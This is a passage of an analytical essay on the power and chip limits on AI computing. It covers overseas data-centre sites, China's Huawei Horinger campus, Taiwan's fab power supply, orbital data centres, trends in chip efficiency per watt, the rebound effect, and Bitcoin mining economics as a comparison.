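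If single sites run out of power, AI companies can therefore probably manage the extra engineering needed to spread training across distant sites. Much of modern training also consists of having a model attempt millions of tasks and scoring the results, which separate sites can do with little communication.

### The Gulf, the Nordic countries and Malaysia

Countries with spare power have announced far more AI capacity than they have built. The three largest operating AI sites in Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking are all in the United States, and each draws more power than the city of San Diego uses on average.

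The Gulf states have cheap gas, strong sunlight and money. The best-known project there is a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI and its partners aimed to open the first 200 MW in 2026. Chips have been at least as much of an obstacle in the region as power. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to the Emirati company G42, and the same number to Humain in Saudi Arabia. A rack of 72 chips draws 142 kilowatts, so each company's full allotment would draw about 69 MW, which either country could easily supply.

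War is now also a risk to data centers in the Gulf. In March 2026, Amazon reported that drones had damaged its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Josh You of Epoch AI concluded that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably would not derail the worldwide buildout but could slow data center expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

The Nordic countries have the longest record. Google opened a data center in Hamina, Finland, in 2011, and Meta opened one in Luleå, in northern Sweden, in 2013. Cold air makes cooling cheap there, and Norway and Sweden have plenty of hydropower. But the spare power is often in the far north, and as more developers arrive, they need new power lines there too.

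Malaysia is the best example of computing relocating. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because of their demand for land and electricity, then resumed in 2022 with tight limits. Developers went across the strait to the Malaysian state of Johor, which had almost no large data centers at the time. By 2025 Johor had roughly half a gigawatt running and several gigawatts planned. The running capacity is a lot for one state to add in a few years, but it equals only about six days of the worldwide additions Patel expected in 2026.

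### China: plenty of power, few chips

Since 2011, China has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire US grid, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. It is still building quickly. PV Tech's *Electricity demand to grow rapidly in ‘new era’ for energy, says IEA* reports that China will account for almost half of the growth in world electricity demand over four years. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes an "electron gap" that could help China compete with the United States in AI.

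China's government also steers data centers toward cheaper electricity through its "East Data, West Computing" program, which sends computing work from crowded eastern cities to inland regions. China had 633 large data centers in 2023, a year into the program (Hanso 2025, *More than Meets the AI*).

One of the program's hubs is in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei, China's largest AI chip developer, has built a campus at Horinger. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to count the cooling units on and around each building. They estimated how much heat the units could remove, which indicates how much power the servers inside can draw. They identified which buildings were running by looking for vapor above cooling towers and colored blurs around moving fans. They used Huawei's sales over time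 to estimate which chips were inside.

They found about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B in operation. Together these chips have the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of the capacity at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The table uses power figures from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Colossus 2*.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
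| Computing (H100-equivalents) | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 13.7 |
| IT power (MW) | 170 | 946 | 5.6 |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | 476 | 1,175 | 2.5 |

Colossus 2 has 14 times as much computing capacity as Horinger because it draws 5.6 times as much power and does 2.5 times as much computing per watt. The estimate for Horinger is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top of that range is 13% of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

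Horinger also seems to have room for more chips. About 76% of the server racks in the surrounding district are reportedly occupied. Some empty racks are normal, and the figure covers more than Huawei's own buildings, but it fits a shortage of chips better than a shortage of power.

### How cheap power makes up for worse chips

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910C chips with optical fiber. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working* reports that the system draws 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 for Nvidia's 72-chip rack, and is about 2.3 times less efficient. Those figures imply that it does roughly 1.7 times as much computing as the Nvidia rack for almost four times the power. The Next Platform's *The Separate But Equal AI Realms Of China And The US* suggests that total costs may not differ much,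 because China spends more on electricity and America spends more on efficient machines.

The extra electricity is affordable. At Horinger's efficiency, matching a gigawatt of Colossus 2's servers would take about 17.5 TWh a year instead of 7.1. At $60 per megawatt-hour, the additional 10.4 TWh would cost about $620 million a year, or 5% of the annual rent for a gigawatt of Nvidia servers. Chinese electricity prices have fallen by nearly 40% in three years, according to Tom's Hardware.

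But power can't replace chips. Compared with an H100, a Huawei 910C does about 0.76 times as much computing and Nvidia's newest chips at Colossus 2 do about 2.5 times as much, so Huawei needs more than three chips to match one of Nvidia's newest. Cheap electricity makes inefficient chips worth running, but someone still has to make them all, and China can't buy the EUV tools that would help make them.

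*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. Memory is the main reason. A longer Epoch AI analysis puts Nvidia's supply of usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at 73 times Huawei's in 2026, falling to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese memory makers expand. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

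Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is even more pessimistic, arguing that Huawei would still produce less than half of Nvidia's output if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. That is hard to reconcile with a 25-fold gap, even allowing for Nvidia's growth. The article argues for keeping export controls, and its case is stronger the further behind China is without foreign chips. It also calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would provide more computing than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would need about 5 GW, including cooling and other supporting equipment, while China has been adding several hundred gigawatts of generating capacity a year.

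Chinese companies' behavior supports the same conclusion. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei postponed selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home. Other Chinese companies rent computers abroad to get access to chips, even though China has abundant electricity. ServerNews relays an estimate that China would have remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, twelve times the computing at Horinger, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Parekh (2026) writes that Washington moved to block such rentals in November 2026, so the 2027 figure may prove too high.

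China's position could improve after 2030. A commenter in the online discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* argues that China might overtake the United States in computing if it develops its own EUV tools while American companies run short of power. Both conditions are possible, and cheap electricity would matter far more once China had the tools. Until then, its power advantage mostly lets it get some use out of chips that would be a poor choice where power is scarce.

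### Taiwan's fabs

Making chips also takes electricity, and most leading-edge chips are made in Taiwan, where the grid is strained. TSMC alone uses about 8 or 9% of Taiwan's electricity. Taiwan closed its last nuclear reactor in May 2025 and imports nearly all its fuel, including gas that passes through the Strait of Hormuz. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January 2026 that he was worried about Taiwan's power supply.

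Taiwan also wants to host data centers. Liu (2026) argues in *AI data centers face mounting power hurdles as Taiwan grid strain deepens* that electricity increasingly determines how fast countries like Taiwan can deploy AI. In 2024 the state utility had to choose between customers, and it stopped approving data centers larger than 5 MW in the north, where many of the island's chip companies are.

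That choice makes sense for the world's AI computing. Suppose an N3 wafer takes 5 megawatt-hours to make, which is probably an overestimate. Making the 55,000 N3 wafers for a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems would then take less than 0.3 TWh in total, while the finished servers would use 7.1 TWh every year. The servers can run anywhere with spare power, but the fabs would take years to replace, so a power shortage in Taiwan could reduce AI computing everywhere, even in countries with spare electricity.

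### Data centers in orbit

Some companies want to leave the grid and run AI chips on satellites. In January 2026 SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centers. Google announced a research project called Suncatcher in November 2025 and planned to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027.

Orbit is attractive because a satellite can follow the line between day and night around the Earth and stay in nearly constant sunlight. That sunlight is about 1.4 times as strong as full sun on the ground, where a solar farm averages only a quarter of its maximum output. Each panel in orbit therefore produces five or six times as much energy over a year, though Google's figure is up to eight times. A gigawatt of constant power takes little more than 1 GW of panels and hardly any batteries in orbit, compared with at least 4 GW of panels on the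 ground. Operators also don't have to buy land or wait for a grid connection.

The savings on electricity are small, though. Power for a gigawatt of servers costs about $3 billion over the five-year life of the chips. Musk has described satellites with 100 kilowatts of computing per metric ton, so a gigawatt would weigh 10,000 tons. Google thinks launch prices could fall to $200 a kilogram by the mid-2030s. At that price, launching a gigawatt would cost $2 billion, but at $1,500 a kilogram, close to the lowest prices in 2025, it would cost $15 billion. The operator would not need a building, but would have to buy solar panels, radiators and satellite frames.

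Musk's weight target is also ambitious. One of Nvidia's current racks weighs almost 1.4 tons and draws 142 kilowatts, so the rack alone uses up the whole weight allowance. SpaceX would have to strip it down drastically to leave room for panels and radiators. The radiators would be large, because a vacuum carries no heat away. A two-sided radiator at 60°C sheds about 1.25 kilowatts per square meter, so a gigawatt needs about 0.8 square kilometers of radiator. All of this is physically possible, but Musk's goal of adding 100 GW a year would mean putting a million tons in orbit annually, which would take 27 launches a day with 100 tons on each rocket.

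Repair in orbit is a harder problem, because about 15% of Blackwell chips need attention after installation and no technician could reach them. Operators could test the chips on the ground and launch only the ones that work, but each month of testing and waiting for a rocket would cost about $1 billion per gigawatt in lost rent. Radiation seems more manageable. When Google exposed one of its processors to a proton beam, the memory, its most sensitive part, began to malfunction only at almost three times the dose expected over five years.

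It is also hard to link satellites as closely as racks on the ground. Google's design uses lasers to link 81 satellites in a cluster about two kilometers across. In a laboratory test, one pair of laser units carried 800 gigabits a second in each direction, roughly what a single chip can send between racks on the ground. A satellite with dozens of chips would need many such links for training. Answering users' questions is easier, because a model that fits on one satellite can run without links to the others and send down only text.

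Even if all of this works, a gigawatt data center in orbit needs as many logic and memory wafers as one in Texas. Launching chips that could have run on the ground adds nothing to the world's computing, so orbital power has almost no value while chips are the binding limit. It would become useful if fabs made more chips than every source of power on the ground could run, including engines, solar farms and sites abroad.

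## How do gains in computing per watt move the limit?

More efficient chips let the same electricity do more computing, so they help most when power is the binding limit. They may not reduce the industry's need for power, because a chip that does more per watt can also draw more watts. The starting point is an identity:

computing = power × computing per watt

If computing grows faster than computing per watt, power use must grow too. At low growth rates, you can estimate the growth in power by subtracting one rate from the other, but AI's rates are so high that you have to divide the growth factors instead. At the record-holding sites, most of the growth in computing still comes from more power, even though computing per watt grows about 40% a year. By Epoch AI's figures, computing there doubles 1.7 times a year, with 1.2 of those doublings coming from more power and 0.5 from efficiency.

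The computing power of all AI chips sold has been growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. The table shows how fast the electrical power needed for each year's new chips would grow if this continued.

| Yearly gain in computing per watt | Yearly growth in power for new chips |
|---|---|
| None | 150% |
| 20% | 108% |
| 40% | 79% |
| 80% | 39% |
| 150% | None |

These rates apply to new chips, but the installed stock improves more slowly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counted more than 15 million H100-equivalents sold by January 2026, which would draw over 10 GW before overhead. That is roughly 1,500 H100-equivalents per megawatt of chip power, only slightly more than the H100's 1,430, even though Nvidia was by then selling mostly Blackwell chips.

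### Better chips can need more power

On the chip side, the calculation starts from wafers:

power demanded = wafers × watts per wafer

Patel's estimate of 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt of Rubin systems implies about 18 kilowatts of load per wafer. Patel's wafer count may be too high, which would make the load per wafer higher. SemiAnalysis's *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) puts a 72-GPU Rubin rack at 180 to 220 kilowatts, so a gigawatt powers 330,000 to 400,000 GPUs, or six or seven per wafer at Patel's count. But a wafer has room for about 60 dies (single pieces of silicon) of the largest printable size. Each Rubin GPU uses two, and its share of the rack's processors and switches adds about one more, so a wafer would yield 20 GPUs if every die worked. Defects and other chips could explain part of the gap.

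The next table compares three generations of Nvidia chips at equal precision, meaning the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. The H100 figures come from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). The Blackwell and Rubin figures come from Chu and colleagues, except for Rubin's 16-bit rating, which is Nvidia's as reproduced by Wccftech. All are peak ratings, which chips rarely reach in real work.

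| | H100 (Hopper) | GB200 (Blackwell) | Rubin at full power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per GPU (watts) | 700 | 1,200 | 2,300 |
| Watts per large die | 700 | 600 | 1,150 |
| 16-bit operations per joule (trillions) | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 8-bit operations per joule (trillions) | 2.8 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| 4-bit operations per joule (trillions) | Not supported | 8.3 | 15.2 |

The 8-bit gains are 47% from Hopper to Blackwell and 83% from Blackwell to Rubin, matching the percentages that gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026) cites from SemiAnalysis.

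Blackwell did more computing per watt than Hopper and drew slightly less power per die. Rubin does 3.5 times as much 8-bit computing per die as Blackwell, but it draws 1.9 times as much power and does 1.8 times as much computing per watt, so about half of the improvement comes from using more electricity.

Higher power draw per GPU can turn a shortage of chips into a shortage of power. TSMC's N3 wafers for AI in 2026 would make enough Rubin systems to draw about 11 GW. A Rubin rack draws 1.5 to 1.6 times as much power as a Blackwell rack with the same number of GPUs. If it drew no more than the Blackwell rack, the systems made from those wafers would draw about 7 GW.

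Chip owners also have some control over watts per wafer. Chu and colleagues report that Nvidia offers two default settings for Rubin, 1,800 and 2,300 watts, and that owners can choose others in software. The higher setting raises the rack's power draw by 20% but its performance by much less. If performance rises by 10%, an owner short of chips is better off with the higher setting, because the extra computing from a gigawatt of servers rents for about $1.2 billion a year and the extra electricity costs little more than $100 million. An owner short of power is better off choosing 1,800 watts and spreading the same supply over more chips. Several large cloud companies and AI developers already run their GPUs below full power, partly because power is limited.

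### Where the gains come from

Much of the recent improvement in computing per watt comes from calculating with shorter numbers. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers needs roughly four times as many parts as one for 8-bit numbers. Moving shorter numbers also takes less energy. Nvidia's chips typically calculate twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, at about the same power.

The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the precision. In the four years from the H100 to Rubin, 16-bit computing per watt rose only 23%, or 5% a year. At 8 bits it rose 28% a year, and from the H100's best format to Rubin's 4-bit format it rose 52% a year. The often-cited figure of 40% a year comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which measured 16-bit arithmetic. Rubin falls well below that trend at 16 bits because Nvidia expects most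 AI work to move to 8 and 4 bits and designed the chip for them.

Developers have halved precision twice, from 16 bits to 4, and can halve it only twice more before each number is a single bit. Models also lose accuracy if the numbers become too imprecise. Rubin can store a model's weights as 3-bit codes, each pointing to one of eight values in a small table (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*). But it still multiplies them as 8-bit numbers, so the saving is mostly in memory.

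Better manufacturing processes contribute less to computing per watt than they used to. TSMC says its N3 process uses about 25 to 35% less power than its 5-nanometer process at the same speed. Nvidia used much of that saving to raise Rubin's clock speed by 25%. Faster clocks usually need a higher voltage, and the energy to switch a circuit rises with the square of the voltage. That is probably why Rubin does less 16-bit computing per watt than Blackwell despite its newer process.

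Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that GPUs for machine learning doubled their computing per watt every three years, or 26% a year. It measured performance in 32-bit arithmetic, so the gains came from manufacturing processes and general chip design. This older trend gives a rough idea of how fast efficiency improves without switching to number formats with fewer bits.

Chip design can matter more than the manufacturing process. Blackwell gained 47% over Hopper at equal precision on the same process generation. For Rubin, Chu and colleagues attribute the 3.5-fold gain in 8-bit and 4-bit speed to 1.4 times as many computing cores, matrix circuits twice as wide, and the 25% faster clock. The wider circuits don't speed up 16-bit work. Rubin's memory is also 2.75 times as fast as Blackwell's, an improvement that peak arithmetic ratings don't measure.

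Cooling and power conversion can still save some electricity. Rubin's servers use only liquid cooling, so they need no fans, and they can run on water as warm as 45°C, which needs no chillers in many climates. Most operators with Blackwell systems still design for water at 20 to 30°C. Rubin's boards also receive electricity at 50 volts instead of 12, which cuts the current needed to deliver 4,800 watts from 400 amps to 96. Because the loss in a wire rises with the square of the current, the loss falls by a factor of 17.

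But these savings are limited. A site whose overhead adds 20 to 40% to its IT power would use only 17 to 29% less electricity if it eliminated that overhead entirely. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, adds that companies have already made the largest saving of this kind by moving work from inefficient corporate data centers to modern cloud ones. AI companies build efficient sites from the start.

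### How large is Rubin's lead in practice?

Vendors claim much larger gains than those in the table. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia's chips, reported that Rubin produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* claims an even larger gain in its title.

Ibarra and colleagues traced CoreWeave's tenfold figure to an old baseline. CoreWeave compared Rubin with a GB200 system running 2025 software, at 150 tokens a second per user. Against the newer GB300 with July 2026 software, Rubin's lead was close to 2 times at speeds up to 100 tokens a second and peaked at about 4 times near 200. A higher figure, 5.4 times at 300, arose only because GB300 could barely run at that speed. The Rubin results came from CoreWeave's test of a pre-production rack running an old model, and SemiAnalysis had not verified them independently.

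A factor of two to four is still large, and it exceeds the gain in peak arithmetic because generating tokens also depends on memory and on links between chips. NVIDIA's claims for the previous generation follow the same pattern. *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* puts GB300 at up to 10 times Hopper on one model and up to 20 times on another. These multiples are largest at speeds or model sizes that the older chip handles badly, so they can't be used as averages for planning power supply.

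Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that, across the whole stock of chips, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing grew 2.6 times. Each unit of computing therefore did about 1.8 times as much useful work as a year earlier. Measured by useful work rather than operations, improvement was considerably faster than 40% a year.

### When should an owner retire old chips?

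One megawatt of IT power can run 800 H100s, since each needs about 1.25 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network. The same megawatt can instead run four Rubin racks at full power, with 288 GPUs in total.

| | 800 H100s | 288 Rubin GPUs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second (quintillions) | 1.6 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| 16-bit operations per second (quintillions) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

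Patel has seen AI companies lease H100s for two to three years at $2.40 an hour each. At that price, the 800 chips earn about $17 million a year. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a Rubin GPU costs its owner $3.57 an hour, including the building and electricity, so 288 of them cost $9 million a year.

If power is the binding limit and Rubins are for sale, the owner should replace the H100s. At the same price per 8-bit operation, the Rubins would earn about $53 million, leaving $44 million after their costs. Prices would fall as other owners did the same, but replacement would still be worthwhile until H100 rents dropped below about $0.60 an hour. Patel similarly says that if Nvidia could make unlimited new chips, an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would rent for $1 once Blackwell was plentiful and $0.70 once Rubin was.

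For work that needs 16-bit precision, Rubin's advantage is only 1.5 times, so replacing the H100s would pay only if they rented for more than about $2.80.

If chips are the binding limit, the owner should keep the H100s. The owner can get only four Rubin racks, whether they go into the old hall or a new one. Removing the H100s to make room would give up $17 million a year and save only the roughly $2 million to $3 million a year that the building and electricity for another megawatt would cost. On those figures, H100s are worth running until their rent falls to 30 or 40 cents an hour.

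The owner compares what the old chips earn with the shadow price of the power and space they use. That price is $44 million when power is scarce and $2 million to $3 million when it is easy to get.

Replacing old chips can only partly relieve a power shortage because it takes so many new ones. The AI chips installed by the end of 2025 needed about 21 GW of IT power. Replacing them with Rubins that draw the same total power would take nearly 1.2 million N3 wafers at Patel's ratio, more than TSMC's whole N3 output in 2026.

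### Does efficiency save electricity?

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power cheap enough for many new purposes. Economists call this the rebound effect. Greater efficiency saves energy only if use of the technology grows by less than efficiency does.

Rubin does about twice as much work per megawatt as GB300 at ordinary speeds, and its tokens cost about two-thirds as much as GB200's. If we treat these as a single comparison with Blackwell, electricity use would rise only if customers bought more than twice as many tokens at the lower price. That requires a price elasticity of demand above 1.7, meaning that a 1% price cut raises token use by more than 1.7%. This is a high bar because electricity is a small part of a token's cost, and the token's price falls more slowly than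 its energy use.

When power is the binding limit, though, more efficient chips increase computing and leave electricity use unchanged, even if demand is less elastic. Customers already want more computing than the available electricity can supply, so every watt saved goes to running another chip.

Actual use has grown far faster than efficiency. Modern Power Systems, citing a study by Epoch AI and the power industry's research institute EPRI, reports that the power needed to train a leading model more than doubled every year for a decade. Ostrovsky writes that larger models and growing demand have outweighed the efficiency gains. ChatGPT grew from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about a billion in June 2026.

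Rebound doesn't explain all of this growth, since models also became more useful. Patel says GPT-5.4 is far better than GPT-4 and much cheaper to run, and he guesses its potential market is above $100 billion, compared with billions or perhaps tens of billions for GPT-4. A better model at the old price would also have attracted customers. As a counterexample to rebound, Mytton notes that for years before the AI boom, digital services grew much faster than their electricity use because data centers became more efficient.

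### How far can conventional chips improve?

Ho and colleagues estimated how much computing per joule conventional chips could ever do. They started with Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Reliable switches need 10 to 100 times more. The researchers then added the energy needed to charge the wires between transistors, which is often the larger cost:

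energy per operation = switches × energy per switch + wires × length × capacitance per meter × voltage²

They gave each quantity a plausible range. A 4-bit operation might need 30 to 3,000 switches, and the voltage might fall to between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. They then drew values at random from these ranges many times, which gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. If a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, this is about 207 times the H100's efficiency.

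One standard deviation in the estimate is a factor of about five either way, so the limit could easily be anywhere from 40 to 1,000 times the H100's computing per watt. If efficiency grew 40% a year from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach the central estimate around 2038, and the ends of that range around 2033 and 2043. Rubin is still about 170 times below the central estimate at 16 bits and about 300 times below it at 4 bits.

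Practical chips may stop improving well before this limit, because the estimate mostly leaves out the energy of fetching data from memory. Ho and colleagues put this energy at about 5 trillionths of a joule per bit for ordinary memory. At that energy per bit, reading Rubin's memory at its full 22 terabytes a second would take about 880 watts, more than a third of the GPU's power. HBM probably needs less energy per bit, but better transistors alone won't eliminate the need for it.

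Other designs could exceed the limit, because the estimate excludes chips that compute inside their memory or send data between circuits as light. It also assumes that a circuit loses its stored energy as heat whenever it switches. Reversible computing would recover most of that energy for the next operation. The startup Vaire Computing is trying to commercialize such chips, but nobody has built a competitive AI processor this way.

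If computing keeps growing at its current pace of 2.5 times a year with no additional power, even the full 207-fold gain would sustain that growth for less than six years.

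## What does Bitcoin mining show about computing priced by electricity?

Like AI, Bitcoin mining turns specialized chips and electricity into revenue, but electricity makes up most of its running costs. When revenue falls, the owners with inefficient machines or expensive power shut down first. In 2021, however, machines were the scarce input, and electricity cost about as small a share of a good machine's revenue as it does in AI today.

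### More machines, same number of coins

Bitcoin is a digital currency whose users record transactions in a shared ledger, in batches called blocks. To add a block, a miner's machines make trillions of guesses a second. Each guess is a short calculation called a hash, and the first miner whose result falls below a target wins new coins and users' fees. Each block has brought 3.125 new bitcoins since 2024, an amount that halves about every four years.

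The Bitcoin software keeps the average at one block every ten minutes. Every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, it raises the difficulty of finding a block if machines have joined and lowers it if they have left, so adding machines doesn't produce more coins. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) reports that on November 27, 2026, difficulty rose 7.61% and the pay for a given amount of hashing fell 7.08%. NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Falls 9.13%, Giving Active Miners Some Breathing Room* (2026) reports that difficulty had dropped 9.13% two weeks earlier. That drop raised the pay of everyone still mining by about 10%.

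### The break-even price of electricity

Miners measure their machines in terahashes per second (TH/s), or trillions of guesses a second, and in petahashes per second (PH/s), which are a thousand times larger. CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* gives the formula for what a unit of hashing earns:

revenue per PH/s per day = coins and fees per day × bitcoin price ÷ total hashing in PH/s

In the day before November 30, 2026, miners earned about 453 bitcoins, less than 1% of them from fees. At $58,918 each, the bitcoins were worth $26.7 million, or about $25.70 for each petahash per second (PH/s) of mining capacity.

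A machine's efficiency is the energy it needs per terahash, in joules. A machine that needs 20 joules per terahash draws 20 kilowatts for each PH/s, so it uses 20 × 24 = 480 kilowatt-hours a day. In general:

break-even price per kilowatt-hour = revenue per PH/s per day ÷ (24 × joules per terahash)

*Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026) compares two machines from Bitmain, the largest manufacturer of mining machines. The older S19K Pro uses 23 joules per terahash, and the current S21 XP uses 13.5. The table applies the formula to both machines, using Belov's revenue figure for December 6, CoinLab's for November 30, and one for November 2 from EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Revenue Per EH/s Falls 14.2% to $33,095 a Day* (2026).

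| Date in 2026 | Revenue per PH/s per day | Break-even for S19K Pro (per MWh) | Break-even for S21 XP (per MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2 | $33.10 | $60 | $102 |
| November 30 | $25.70 | $47 | $79 |
| December 6 | $19.04 | $34 | $59 |

The S21 XP and the older S19K Pro earn the same for each hash, but the S19K Pro uses 70% more electricity to compute it. Belov calculates that on December 6, with electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour, the S21 XP still made 77 cents a day after electricity costs, while the S19K Pro lost about a dollar. Five weeks earlier, both would have been worth running at that electricity price.

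An owner with electricity at $30 could keep the old machine running. Cheap power makes up for an inefficient machine, as it does for Huawei's AI chips in China, so old mining machines tend to end up where electricity is cheapest.

### Running costs and full costs

The best data on miners' costs come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025). It surveyed 49 companies that did 48% of the world's Bitcoin hashing in mid-2024. Their median electricity price was $45 per megawatt-hour, and other cash expenses added $10.50, so electricity made up 81% of running costs.

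That percentage excludes the cost of the machines. The Cambridge researchers put the capital cost of mining at up to $1.2 million per megawatt, though a machine price they quote elsewhere implies about $1.8 million. Spread over five years of constant use, these two figures add $27 to $41 per megawatt-hour. Electricity is then about half of the full cost, compared with 7% for AI in Epoch AI's model.

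A mining machine can be worth running even when it isn't worth buying. On December 6 an S21 XP earned $59 per megawatt-hour, slightly more than the median miner's running costs of $55.50, so an owner would keep it on. But a new machine would need to earn at least $83 per megawatt-hour to pay for itself, so there was little reason to buy more.

Bitcoin mining used about 138 TWh a year in mid-2024. By December 2025 the annual rate had reached about 190 TWh, according to preliminary results from Cambridge's second survey, reported in The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*. That is an average of about 22 GW, and at $45 per megawatt-hour it would cost $8.6 billion a year, or 88% of what miners were earning at the end of November 2026. At the December 6 rate they would earn $7.2 billion a year, less than the electricity would cost, so many of them would have to find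 cheaper power or switch off. This estimate is rough because the electricity price is from 2024 and the fleet has probably become more efficient since 2025.

Survey data on location are weaker. The United States accounted for 75% of the mining activity that companies reported in 2024, followed by Canada with 7% and Paraguay with 3%. But American companies were more willing to respond, nobody reported activity in China, and another estimate of the American share is 36%.

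### When machines were scarce

Bitcoin rose from about $10,000 in September 2020 to more than $60,000 in April 2021. Many industries were short of chips at the time, and by January 2021 Bitmain's mining machines had sold out months ahead. The price of efficient machines rose with bitcoin's, peaking at about $119 per TH/s in May 2021. By the end of 2022, when bitcoin had lost about three quarters of its peak value, these machines sold for about $16 per TH/s.

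Electricity was a minor expense during the boom. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance calculated the margin on a machine that used 30 joules per terahash, among the most efficient available in 2020, with electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour. At the peak, electricity took 9% of the machine's revenue, so the owner could have paid more than $500 per megawatt-hour without losing money. Even bought at $119 per TH/s, the machine would have paid for itself in about 11 months if revenue had stayed that high.

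Extra electricity was therefore worth little to a miner who couldn't get machines. Buyers were bidding up the price of machines while electricity stayed cheap relative to revenue, which is strong evidence that machines were the binding limit.

Hashing also lagged behind the price of bitcoin. It rose only 18% in 2021, although bitcoin ended that year about 60% higher. It then rose 50% in 2022, partly because machines that miners had ordered during the boom were still arriving, even though bitcoin lost almost two thirds of its value that year.

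### How fast mining recovered from China's ban

China's crackdown accounts for some of the slow growth in 2021. Chinese authorities closed mining sites across the country in May and June, and worldwide hashing fell by about half, from roughly 180 exahashes per second in mid-May to less than 90 in early July. (An exahash is a thousand petahashes.) In early July difficulty fell 28%, the largest cut in Bitcoin's history, so miners elsewhere earned much more for the same work.

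Bitcoin's hash rate was back to 168 exahashes per second by the end of 2021, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, and difficulty set a new record in January 2022. The recovery took about six months from the lowest point. If the lost machines used 50 joules per terahash on average, the industry had replaced roughly 4 or 5 GW in that time.

For part of 2021, a shortage of mining machines gave way to a shortage of places to plug them in. Chinese owners had machines in storage and competed for space in North America and Kazakhstan, while prices for used machines fell.

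But relocation explains only part of the recovery. Manufacturers were also delivering new machines, and some miners in China resumed mining in secret. Estimates from early 2022 put about a fifth of the world's hashing in China. The Cambridge researchers describe moving the machines as costly and tedious, and some owners never got theirs back.

An AI company could not move existing capacity this quickly, because AI racks need liquid cooling and fast networks. A mining machine is light enough to carry and needs only power, moving air and a basic internet connection.

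### From mining to AI hosting

By 2026 several American mining companies were signing long leases with AI companies. In November, Riot Platforms announced that an unnamed AI developer would lease 910 MW of IT capacity at its site in Corsicana, Texas, for 15 years. 品傳媒's *Riot與前沿AI實驗室簽910MW、15年租約 長期合約營收達380億美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of Riot's press release, gives the terms:

- The lease is worth about $28 billion, with an average rent of about $1.8 billion a year.
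- The tenant pays for all 910 MW whether or not it uses them, and also pays nearly all operating costs.
- Construction should cost about $6 million per megawatt. Riot contributes $2 million of that, and the rest comes from project financing that the tenant repays.
- Riot is due to deliver 400 MW in September 2027 and the rest in two stages by July 2028.

Riot also sold 20,264 bitcoins in the first nine months of the year, mainly to pay for data centers, according to NewsBTC's *Riot Sells More Than 20,000 Bitcoin as AI Data-Centre Contracts Reach $38B* (2026).

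Other companies are further along. Core Scientific earned $215.4 million in the third quarter from housing other companies' computers and billed for 485 MW (NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026)). That is about $1.8 million per megawatt a year, close to Riot's $2 million. TeraWulf got about 83% of its third-quarter sales from leases for AI and similar work, while its mining revenue fell 69.5% from a year earlier (EconoTimes' *TeraWulf Revenue Climbs 50.7% as HPC Leasing Reaches 83% of Sales* (2026)). Cipher extended one lease to 20 years, worth a total of $9.1 billion (NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026)).

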